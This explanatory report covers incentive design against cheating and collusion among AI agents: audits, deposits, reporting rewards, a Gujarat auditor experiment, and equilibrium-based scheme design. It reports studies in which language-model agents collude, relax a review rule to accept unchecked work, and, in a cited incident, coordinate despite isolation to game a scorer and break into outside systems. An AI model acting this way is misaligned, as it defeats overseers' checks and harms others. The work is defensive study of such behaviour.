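Agarwal and colleagues suggest a form of commitment for training AI systems. A slower and more accurate judge rules on every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random share of the others. The random draw happens after the auditor has decided, so neither agent can predict it. If the share is 10% and the judge makes no mistakes, a loss of more than 10 points deters cheating that would gain 1 point, even if the auditor never flags anything. This is only a proposal, and its full equilibrium has not yet been worked out.

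Random review also lets the designer estimate how many violations the auditor misses. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 submissions, and the judge finds that 80 of them are bad. The judge also reviews a random 90 of the other 900 and finds 9 bad ones. Since the judge reviewed one in ten of these, the auditor missed an estimated 90 bad submissions. The estimated total is therefore 80 + 90 = 170, or 17% of all submissions. Dividing the 89 bad submissions found by the 190 reviewed would give 47%. A smaller random share requires less reviewing but makes the estimate less precise.

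### Choosing the penalty, the audit rate and the inspectors' pay

The choice depends mainly on whether the designer can control the audit rate. If the software company can, it should set the rate above T / D, with a margin for error in its estimate of the temptation T. If T could be as high as 1.5 and D is 4, the company needs to test more than 37.5% of submissions. Raising D to 10 would lower that threshold to 15%.

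Mistaken verdicts are a reason not to raise the penalty much further. Suppose again that audits reject 90% of bad patches and 10% of sound fixes, and that T is 1. With D at 2, the company must test 62.5% of submissions, and about 6% of sound fixes wrongly lose 2 points. With D at 10, it must test 12.5%, and about 1% of sound fixes wrongly lose 10 points. The average loss is the same, but fewer agents bear it and each loses more. People tend to dislike such risks and may avoid difficult work because of them. In training, rare, large penalties also give an AI agent a noisier signal to learn from.

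If the reviewers decide how often to audit, their costs and pay determine compliance, so the company should start with those. Making audits cheaper is the safest change because it raises compliance without giving reviewers a reason to want more violations. With a catch reward of 4, halving the cost of an audit raises compliance from 60% to 70%.

The company could also penalise reviewers when a random review finds a bad patch that they missed. If it randomly reviews 10% of the submissions that reviewers let through and deducts 20 points for each miss, the expected penalty for letting a bad patch through is 2 points. This raises compliance to 71%, the same as increasing the catch reward from 4 to 6 would. Unlike a larger catch reward, the penalty doesn't make bad patches profitable for reviewers. But it works only if the company continues the random reviews even when they find nothing.

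## Preventing agents from colluding against the scheme

Penalising reviewers for the bad patches they miss deters a reviewer acting alone, but it may not deter one colluding with the author. Suppose a bad patch saves its author 6 points of effort, and the author loses 10 points if anyone rejects it. Testing takes reviewers no effort. The company rechecks a random fifth of approved patches and deducts 10 points from the reviewer for each bad one it finds. An author that sends a bad patch to an honest reviewer gains 6 points and loses 10. A reviewer that approves a bad patch gains nothing and loses 2 points on average. Neither can gain alone, so exploitability is zero.

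An author and a reviewer can profit by colluding. If the reviewer covers for the author, only a recheck can catch them. The author saves 6 points and loses an average of 2 in penalties, for a net gain of 4, while the reviewer loses an average of 2. If the author then transfers 3 points to the reviewer, each ends up 1 point ahead. Agents that review each other's patches don't need a transfer, because each gains 4 points as an author and loses 2 as a reviewer. A pool of 20 agents contains 190 pairs that could collude. To deter a pair, the company has to make their combined expected penalty larger than the 6 points they save. At a recheck rate of one in five, the two penalties must total more than 30 points, up from the current 20.

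*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the conditions that help people collude. Collusion is easiest in a small group that is hard for newcomers to enter, and whose members interact repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Most remedies remove one of these conditions or make collusion less rewarding.

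### Separating who pays from who is judged

In many audit markets, firms choose and pay their own auditors, as project owners did under Joint Implementation, so auditors known for leniency win more business. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996.

Gujarat let plants hire their own auditors, although its other rules looked strict. An audit team could cover at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

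Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones for two years. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
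- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

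Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at plants under the old rules. There, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), while 59% of the backchecks were above it. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, probably because these attract little attention:

| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
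|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported fewer compliant readings under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants discharged less into water. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme values were real. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

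The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. Closure warnings and power cuts made up fewer than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit. More accurate reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

#### One package

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or return some of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

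When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But the bonus began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

#### What Gujarat kept

In 2012, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from an organisation that supported the experiment, the High Court also had to agree, and random assignment and fixed fees took effect only in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that software now picks the auditors, so neither the regulator nor the auditors have any say in who audits a plant.

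The rechecks had still not started in 2019. Officials were reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to the plants. A former official told 3ie that only the "practicable" suggestions had gone ahead. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. If Duflo and colleagues are right about how the parts of the reform depend on each other, Gujarat left out one that the others need. A plant can no longer choose its auditor, but it can still bribe its assigned auditor to ignore violations.

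There is little later evidence. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. It found mismatches between the auditors' air readings and the regulator's own data, but doesn't give their number or size. It also concluded that the purpose of the audits was "defeated", mainly because the reports omitted total emissions and were not available to the public. The review does not establish that false reporting has returned, because honest readings can also differ and the plants included power stations and refineries, unlike the small and medium-sized plants in the experiment. It also shows how stretched the regulator is, since the number of permits it oversaw more than tripled between 2007–08 and 2019–20, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter.

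Two other states considered the reform but did not adopt it. India's national audit rules, issued in August 2025, do assign auditors at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that an official's findings override an auditor's when they conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits. It also suggests, among other options, that regulators review a random subset of audits, which is close to the part of the reform that Gujarat dropped.

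### Random assignment and repeated contact

Random assignment makes it unlikely that a cheating author draws a partner as reviewer. Suppose some of the 20 repair agents agree to approve one another's bad patches, and the company draws each reviewer from the other 19 agents after the author has submitted. When the author draws a partner, the two gain 2 points between them, as before. When the author draws an honest reviewer, it loses 4. Colluding therefore gains points on average only if more than two-thirds of draws produce a partner, which requires at least 14 of the 20 agents to collude. If only two agents colluded, they would lose an average of 3.7 points per bad patch.

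If an agent learns which reviewer has been drawn for its patch before writing it, it can choose to cheat only when the reviewer is a partner, so even two colluding agents can profit.

Agents that can't pay each other directly can still collude by trading favours if they work together repeatedly. In the example, a reviewer who approves a partner's bad patch loses 2 points, and the author gains 4. A selfish reviewer would do this only if it thought the chance of a similar favour in return was above one half. Rotating partners lowers that chance, and Idowu and colleagues note that public agencies rotate their staff partly for this reason. But Gujarat's three-year limit had not kept auditors honest, because a lenient auditor could expect its reputation to attract other plants. Rotation also gives agents less time to learn the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for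 longer than a year, since they need time to understand a client's books.

A designer can also limit what agents see of one another. Idowu and colleagues describe how bidders in open auctions can signal their intentions and punish anyone who undercuts the group, whereas sealed bids let a member defect before the others notice. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices because the announcements helped them coordinate.

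### Deposits

A deposit gives the designer something to take away. Suppose colluding gains a group G points, the designer detects it with probability p, and detection cancels the gain and forfeits a deposit of D. The group then expects to gain (1 − p)G and lose pD, so collusion doesn't pay if

D > G × (1 − p) / p

If the group keeps the gain even after detection, the deposit must exceed G / p.

| Chance of detection | Deposit per point gained, if detection cancels the gain | Deposit per point gained, if it doesn't |
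|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 20 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

For a group that shares its money, G is the joint gain and D is the sum of the members' deposits. If two agents would gain 20 points together and p is 0.2, each should deposit more than 40 points.

Cancelling the gain matters more when agents collude repeatedly. If they pass ten bad patches in a batch and the company rechecks each patch with a probability of one in five, it has about an 89% chance of catching at least one. If one discovery cancels the gains from the whole batch, a deposit of 1.2 times the gain from a single patch is enough to deter the agents. The deposit needed to deter a single bad patch, four times the gain, is therefore more than enough for the batch. If the agents keep the gains, the deposit has to be 11.2 times the gain from a single patch.

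A large deposit, like any large penalty, makes mistaken verdicts more expensive. It also ties up honest agents' money and keeps out those that can't afford it.

### Rewards for reporting

The deposit condition depends on p, the chance of detection, which designers can easily overestimate. A reward for reporting makes the scheme less sensitive to that error. Suppose the two agents above each stand to gain 10 points and have each deposited 45, but the true chance of detection is 5%, not the estimated 20%. Staying silent is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 45 = 7.25 points to each. If the first to report gets its deposit back and a reward of more than 7.25 points, reporting is the better choice.

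The reward must also stay below the 45 points that the partner forfeits. With a reward of 50 points, two agents could stage collusion, have one report the other, and share a profit of 5 points. With a reward of 25, they would lose 20 points between them.

Competition authorities use the same idea. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a long-running cartel among truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion.

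#### An experiment with language models

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that rewards robots and other agents that run on language models for reporting collusion. Each agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins. An agent that reports collusion before any damage occurs receives the deposits of the others involved. The reporting agent must also put down a second deposit of the same size, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the report.

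This design sets rewards at the upper limit, giving the reporter everything its partners forfeit. A group that shares its money can therefore have one member report the rest and lose nothing overall. Paying out only part of the forfeited deposits, for example half, would close this gap. The deadline stops agents from profiting from collusion and then collecting a reward, but it also leaves them no reason to reveal collusion that has already done harm, as MAN did.

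Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes false accusations unprofitable. But the reward for a false report grows in proportion to the deposit, so profitability depends on how often the manager accepts false reports, not on the size of the deposit. Accusing one agent is profitable if the manager accepts false reports more than half the time, and accusing four is profitable if the manager accepts them more than a fifth of the time.

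In simulations with ten agents, Liu and colleagues varied the honesty deposit and recorded how often three language models chose to collude. With no deposit, all three always colluded. At the models' most predictable setting, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000. With more randomness in the models' choices, collusion by all three fell close to zero only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 points. For comparison, an honest agent earned about 7,000 points in a run.

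The researchers also removed parts of the scheme. Without anonymity for reporters, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. Without the reporting reward, ChatGPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%.

The models were not simply calculating their payoffs. Liu and colleagues' formula, which sets the reward above everything a colluder could earn, calls for a deposit of up to 50,000 points in this simulation, far more than it took to deter the models. Without the reporting reward, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000, although a larger penalty should never make collusion more attractive. Designers should therefore test deposits on the models they plan to use.

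Anonymity is meant to protect agents that report others from revenge by the rest of the group. Liu and colleagues use cryptography to hide which agent sent a report, even from the manager. In a group of two, however, the accused agent can infer that the other one reported it. Random rechecks can help, because the accused then can't tell whether a report or a recheck exposed it.

### Agents that stop checking each other

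Reviewers can also stop checking each other's work without agreeing to do so. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied pairs of AI agents over ten rounds. In each round, both agents completed a task and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. In the main test, the logs were typically thousands of characters long, but the agents could exchange only about 1,000, so the rules required them to reject every time.

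The agents' points, however, depended on whether their verdicts matched the quality of the work, and the work was correct 87% of the time. Accepting work without checking it earned an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while rejecting it earned 1.3. An agent that followed the rules was repeatedly told it had been wrong. Agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, rejected unchecked work at first but soon wrote themselves notes that relaxed the rule. Over the ten rounds, both agents accepted unchecked work 65% of the time.

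Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but neither agent needs the other's help. Each earns more by accepting regardless of what its partner does, so checking the agents individually would have revealed the problem.

Penalising bad approvals more heavily is an unreliable fix. Suppose a verdict scores 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, with a further penalty for accepting bad work. If the work is correct with probability p, rejecting it unchecked scores better on average than accepting it unchecked only when the extra penalty exceeds (4p − 2) / (1 − p). This threshold rises as agents get better at their tasks, from about 11 points when p is 0.87 to 36 when it is 0.95 and 196 when it is 0.99.

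Luo and colleagues instead based the training reward on evidence:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

An agent without the log now does better by rejecting, however reliable its partner is. It does better still by obtaining the log and judging correctly, so it has no reason to reject everything. Luo and colleagues also rewarded each agent for solving its own task, because training agents only on their verdicts had made them worse at their work.

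After fewer than 200 training interactions, the rate at which both agents accepted unchecked work fell from 65% to 1% on ten new sequences of tasks, with no detectable change in how many tasks they solved. When agents could send the whole log, the share of verdicts in which an agent had the log and accepted the work rose from 40.5% to 50.5%. A trained agent kept refusing unchecked work when paired with an untrained partner, but the partner didn't change its behaviour.

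The method needs evidence that a program can verify. Luo and colleagues' program confirmed that the log had arrived, but not that the agent had read it. In the repair pool, the company could withhold the reward for a reviewer's verdict unless its own system had recorded the reviewer running the tests. That would stop reviewers from approving patches without testing them, but a reviewer that wanted to help an author could still run weak tests. The company would therefore have to choose the tests itself or recheck some of the results.

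### When operators can copy or replace agents

Several of these remedies assume that an agent keeps the same identity and has something to lose. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer whose model has been banned could change it slightly and release it under a new name. The developer then loses no more from the ban than it spends on a new identity. If a new identity costs 4 points and the chance of detection is 20%, the deposit condition implies that the threat of exclusion deters only gains below 1 point.

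Deposits hold up better because the designer collects them in advance. They should come from the agent's operator, the person or firm that runs it, and an operator's record should carry over to any new agent it runs. A new operator can still start with a clean record, so the designer may want to require larger deposits from newcomers or give them only low-value work at first. Both measures also make entry harder for honest newcomers, and closed groups can collude more easily.

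A company that runs its own agents can't usefully fine them, because it would only be moving its own money around, but it can retrain them. When agents share one set of parameters, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, a correction learned from one agent's mistakes changes every agent. Replacing a single agent with another copy would not change how it behaves.

It is also difficult to work out which agent to blame. Idowu and colleagues note that investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but it is hard to tell which part of a model's training led it to coordinate, or whether it intended to. A designer can avoid the question by penalising the result. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, described by Idowu and colleagues, pricing programs lost points whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. Such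 a rule would also penalise an honest seller who charges more because of higher costs.

Rewards for reporting collusion work only if the partners have separate interests. If one operator owns both agents, it forfeits the deposit and collects the reward, so neither agent has a reason to report the other. Copies of a model that share a goal may not report each other even when they have different owners. The designer should count an operator's agents as one party when setting deposits and should not rely on them to expose each other.

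Erasing agents' memories counters collusive habits that form during use. In Luo and colleagues' game, agents never approved unchecked work in the first round, and an earlier study by Shi and colleagues found that limiting the history agents could see reduced the problem. But agents without memories are less useful on long tasks, and erasing memories doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. Two copies of a model that have never interacted may still treat each other leniently because they reason the same way.

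Random assignment has the same weakness. If all 20 repair agents run on one model that has learned to approve its own bad patches, any reviewer drawn will approve them. Drawing reviewers from a different model would help, unless that model has the same habit. The company can check for this by submitting patches it knows are bad.

Agents are also hard to keep apart. Luo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents found a way to exchange messages during a security evaluation, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to make the evaluation's scorer pass unsolvable tasks. A designer should therefore assume that agents can communicate when setting deposits and recheck rates.

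## Computing a scheme by modelling how agents will respond

The schemes so far have been simple enough to solve by hand. When the rules have many adjustable parts, or many agents respond to one another, a designer can have a computer search for the best version. The search has two levels. At the lower level, agents settle into an equilibrium under a given set of rules. At the upper level, the designer picks the rules with the best equilibrium. If θ stands for the rules, x for the agents' behaviour and V for the value to the designer, the problem is to

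maximise V(θ, x) over θ, where x is an equilibrium under θ

### Why the response belongs inside the calculation

Suppose the repair company opens its pool to outside agents and pays p points for each accepted fix. (The numbers here are separate from the earlier ones.) It receives 10p good fixes, worth 5 points each. The payment also attracts newcomers, who submit 2p² junk fixes that each cost the company 1 point to clean up. Reviewers can't tell the two apart, so the company pays for both. Its net value is

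50p − 10p² − 2p²(1 + p)

| How the designer treats junk | Price | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2.5 | 62.5 | 18.75 |
| Counts it, but assumes the amount is fixed | 2.07 | 34 | 34 |
| Anticipates how it changes with the price | 1.51 | 41 | 41 |

The designer in the middle row starts at a price of 2.5, counts 12.5 junk fixes, and chooses the best price assuming this number won't change. It then recounts and repeats until the price settles at 2.07. Nothing looks wrong there, because the forecast matches what happens, but the company still earns 7 points less than it could because the designer never accounts for the fact that a lower price would bring in less junk.

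### Differentiating through an equilibrium

The designer can find the best price by following the slope. At a price of 2.5, a small increase makes the good fixes more expensive, at a rate of 25 points of value per point of price, and brings in extra good fixes worth the same amount. These effects cancel, so a designer who ignores junk stops there. But the increase also makes the existing junk more expensive (12.5) and attracts more of it (35), so the full slope is −47.5. If the designer changes the price by 0.02 times the slope at each step, the price goes from 2.5 to 1.55, then 1.52, then 1.51.

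Here a formula gives the agents' response. In most games the response is an equilibrium, which may be hard to compute, may not be the only one, and may jump when the rules change slightly, leaving no slope to guide improvements to the rules. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) gets around these problems by using correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. A game can have many correlated equilibria, so the method selects the most random one and lets agents fall short of their best response by up to 0.01. That equilibrium is unique and has a slope almost everywhere.

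Their method trains a neural network to write the rules:

1. A program draws a random problem, such as a set of costs for the agents and the chances that their actions lead to various outcomes.
2. The network proposes payments for each outcome.
3. Another network, which the researchers trained beforehand and then froze, predicts the equilibrium under those payments.
4. The program calculates how good the predicted equilibrium is for the designer.
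5. It traces this result back through the predictor to find how each payment should change, and adjusts the first network.

In one example, a father pays two children to put up a Christmas tree. He can see whether the tree is standing, missing or burnt, but not who helped. After training, the network can propose payments for a new problem of this kind without searching again.

Thoma and colleagues solved games with two players and between 2 and 16 actions each. The computation grows with the number of combinations of actions, which is 256 for the largest of these games. Twenty agents with two options each have over a million combinations, and twenty with five options each have about 95 trillion. The method therefore can't yet model every agent in the repair pool individually.

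### Replacing a crowd with its average

If agents are interchangeable, the designer can track what share of them takes each action instead of tracking every agent. This means an agent's reward may depend on its own situation, its own action and the overall mix of behaviour, but not on which agents are doing what. The calculation then takes no longer for a million agents than for a hundred. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach.

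The algorithm starts with a trial scheme and an arbitrary mix of behaviour. It repeatedly shifts the mix towards actions that leave agents better off, 400 times in the auction tests, until agents have little to gain by changing. It then works backwards through these steps to find how a small change in the scheme would have altered the final mix, and improves the scheme accordingly. For an auction with 25 rounds, the researchers' method for this backward pass used 95% less memory than the standard one.

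Corecco and colleagues prove that the error from treating N agents as an infinite crowd shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the error. The general proof requires rewards to change smoothly with the mix of behaviour, so a separate proof covers auctions, where a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner.

In one test, simulated visitors spread out along a beach with a bar in the middle, and the algorithm found prices for each spot that reduced crowding. In others, a seller offered goods over four or five rounds, and a network with about 200,000 parameters decided how many to sell and at what price. The network earned more than auctions in which winners pay their bids, and more than schemes found by search methods that don't use gradients. With about 100 bidders, revenue was already very close to the amount predicted for infinitely many bidders.

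Twenty agents may be too few for a model of the average to be accurate, especially when the scheme has a threshold. Suppose each repair agent writes quick patches on a quarter of days, chosen independently. On average, five agents do so, which makes 55 submissions in total, and the reviewers can check 60 with care. On about one day in five, seven or more agents write quick patches and the reviewers skim, but a model of the average would predict that they never do. With 2,000 agents and 100 times the reviewing capacity, the reviewers would almost never skim, unless the agents were copies of one model that all wrote quick patches on the same days.

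### Steering agents that are still learning

Both methods assume that agents will reach the equilibrium the designer computed. Agents that learn by trial and error may reach a worse one. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. From three of the four starting points shown, the learners ended up in the worst equilibrium.

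One solution is to pay agents temporarily. Each agent gets a small bonus for the desired action, plus compensation for what it loses because others haven't switched yet. The desired action is then best for every agent regardless of what the others do. The compensation shrinks as agents switch, and the designer can make the bonus very small.

Suppose all 20 agents in the original repair pool are writing quick patches. The company could offer an extra 21 points to any agent that writes thorough fixes on a day when at least six others write quick patches. On those days, thorough work would earn 41 points instead of 20, while quick patches would earn 40. On other days, thorough work already earns 20 points and quick patches earn 10. Once everyone has switched, the company pays nothing extra. The offer requires the company to recognise thorough work. If it only counted submissions, an agent could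 collect the extra points by submitting two quick patches and stopping.

Zhang and colleagues assume that agents have "no regret", meaning that over a long run an agent's average payoff doesn't fall noticeably below what its best fixed strategy would have earned. Under this assumption they establish how much steering must cost:

- No fixed total budget works for every length of run. An agent can pass up any fixed sum without noticeably lowering its average, if the run is long enough.
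- The average payment per round can shrink to zero. When agents act once and simultaneously, halving the guaranteed limit on the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds.
- When a game has several moves and the designer sees only the moves actually made, no fixed cap on the payment in a single round works for every game. If the cap can rise with the length of the run, steering is possible again, but halving the limit takes 256 times as many rounds.

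These are worst-case guarantees, and the method did better in tests on benchmark games, including a simplified form of poker. A small fixed cap was usually enough for a standard learning algorithm to reach the exact equilibrium.

Payments can fade only if the desired behaviour is already an equilibrium without them. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies large populations where this may not be true, and where the designer doesn't know the agents' rewards or how their actions change their situations. The designer has to pay agents to try different actions so that it can learn about the game, while also moving them towards the behaviour it wants. Widmer and colleagues prove that the average gap between the agents' behaviour and the desired behaviour goes to zero, and that the average payment approaches what a designer who knew the game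 would pay to sustain that behaviour.

They need a stronger assumption, that agents have no regret over every stretch of the run as well as over the whole run. The designer must also be able to observe the overall mix of behaviour. Related methods, such as the one in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), learn agents' preferences from their responses while the scheme runs.

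### The AI Economist

The AI Economist, a project at the software company Salesforce, was the best-known early attempt to learn a scheme and the agents' responses together. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which four or ten simulated agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. Both the agents and the planner learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever has brought them higher rewards. An agent's reward is its income after tax, with diminishing returns, minus the burden of its work. The planner's reward is a measure of social welfare.

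Training the agents and the planner at once is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. The researchers therefore introduced the burden of work gradually, then taxes. The taxes were highly random at first, so that the agents learned to respond to many rates before the planner began to optimise. Agarwal and colleagues took the opposite approach with their solver and auditor, whose rewards changed before either could settle.

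The comparison was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. In a one-step economy of 100 agents, where the formula is correct, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the building economy, it did better than the formula:

| Measure of welfare | Gain with 4 agents | Gain with 10 agents |
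|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The formula did worse partly because it leaves out second-order effects. When the tax rate on incomes of 204 to 510 coins rose, the two least skilled agents became poorer, although both earned far less than that, because the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone from them. An ordinary statistical estimate of how strongly income responds to tax was 0.87, but the formula worked best when the researchers used a value of about 3.

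#### How the agents avoided tax

The planner set its highest tax rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates just above that range. High earners learned to exploit this by moving income between years. Suppose the tax is 10% on the first 40 coins, 50% on the next 120 and 10% on anything more. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64 a year, or 128 in total. If it earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 80. Bunching income like this never lowers the bill when rates only rise with income, and Zheng and colleagues saw no such avoidance under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes.

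The planner learned alongside agents that were avoiding tax, so its gains already account for avoidance. This is the main advantage of including agents' responses in the calculation. The agents continued to avoid tax, presumably because eliminating avoidance would have reduced welfare overall.

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper from the project, also tested a learned tax policy on people recruited online. In simulation, the learned policies had achieved a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than the alternatives, including the Saez formula. With people, the learned policy achieved about the same trade-off as the formula but did better on welfare weighted towards low earners.

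#### Language models as taxpayers

Later work replaced the specially trained agents with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Each worker had a personal description based on US census data and chose how many hours to work. Another copy of the model set the tax rates for seven brackets. The models learned only from records of earlier results in their prompts, and their parameters never changed.

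The planner's taxes raised the simulation's measure of welfare by 93% compared with the US schedule. But when the researchers tried small changes to the rates on a grid and kept the best, the gain was 114%.

The experiment also shows how long a designer should wait between changes. Workers took about 120 steps to adjust to new taxes. The planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with tax years of 128 steps. Lengthening the years further brought no improvement.

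### Choosing among several equilibria

When a scheme has several equilibria, its value depends on which one agents play, so computing a single value requires an assumption about which they will play. An optimistic designer assumes the equilibrium it likes best, while a pessimistic designer assumes the worst. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) describes the optimistic assumption as the usual approach in information design, the study of what to tell agents to influence them.

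The two can recommend different schemes. In the repair pool, suppose a working repair is worth 30 points to the company. Under the original scheme, the thorough equilibrium (40 repairs for 400 points) is worth 800, and the quick one (20 repairs for 800 points) loses 200. For an extra 60 points a day, the company could hire enough reviewers to check 100 submissions carefully. Quick patches would then never be profitable, and the only equilibrium would be the thorough one, now worth 740.

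| Scheme | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 800 | −200 |
| More reviewers | 740 | 740 |

An optimistic search values each scheme only at its best equilibrium, so it picks the original scheme, with a value of 800. But if there is more than a 6% chance of ending up in the quick equilibrium, hiring the reviewers is better. An optimistic search over thousands of schemes will therefore tend to find those with an attractive equilibrium that agents may never play.

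Assuming the worst equilibrium can be too pessimistic if all the agents would prefer a different one. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) therefore considers only equilibria in which the agents could not all do better by moving to another, and assumes the worst of those. This doesn't help the repair company. Its agents all earn more in the quick equilibrium, so that is the one that remains.

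The computational methods mostly avoid both extremes, but not always for a good reason. Thoma and colleagues point out that the most random equilibrium is never the most favourable estimate in their contract problems. It isn't the worst case either. Corecco and colleagues set the issue aside and use whichever equilibrium their updates reach. *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (2021) first assumes that there is only one equilibrium, then handles other cases by adding a term to the agents' costs. The term makes the calculation well defined, but real agents' costs may not include it. In two-level reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on where training ends, and the only way to check for others is to rerun it from different starting points.

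#### Designing the choice into the scheme

Rules are safer when less depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) describes a family of payment rules for online platforms under which one equilibrium has the highest total welfare and is at least as good for every creator as any other equilibrium. Creators can reach it by repeatedly playing best responses, but whether they do may still depend on where they start, as it does in the repair pool.

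In *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee that also covers bad equilibria. They study contracts that pay each agent a fixed share of the group's result, in settings where each extra contribution adds less the more the group has already done. An algorithm can set the shares so that, however many agents there are, the designer gets at least a constant fraction of the best outcome under any contract, even if the agents are no-regret learners who settle into the worst outcome they could reach.

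However, the theorem shows only that such a constant exists, and a small one would guarantee little. Dütting and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible for a somewhat wider class of group results. The contracts also require the designer to measure the result it cares about, which the repair company can't do in time to base pay on it.

### When the simulator becomes a proxy

A scheme's simulated value is a proxy for its value in use. A search that maximises simulated value can select schemes that score well only because of mistakes in the simulator, even if every simulated agent behaves exactly as intended.

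Thoma and colleagues measured this effect. They scored their network's proposed payments first with the equilibrium predictor they had used in training, then with an exact solver. In the contract tests, the outcomes were worth between −5 and 5 to the designer. In the scheduling tests, agents chose machines for their jobs, and the designer set taxes to make the last machine finish sooner.

| Test | Gain according to the predictor | Gain according to the exact solver | Share of cases not made worse (predictor, exact solver) |
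|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.05 | 79%, 52% |
| Contracts, coarse correlated equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.20 | 83%, 75% |
| Scheduling, correlated equilibrium | 0.34 | 0.10 | 88%, 57% |
| Scheduling, coarse correlated equilibrium | 0.21 | 0.05 | 99%, 84% |

(In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents must decide whether to follow a recommendation before they see it.)

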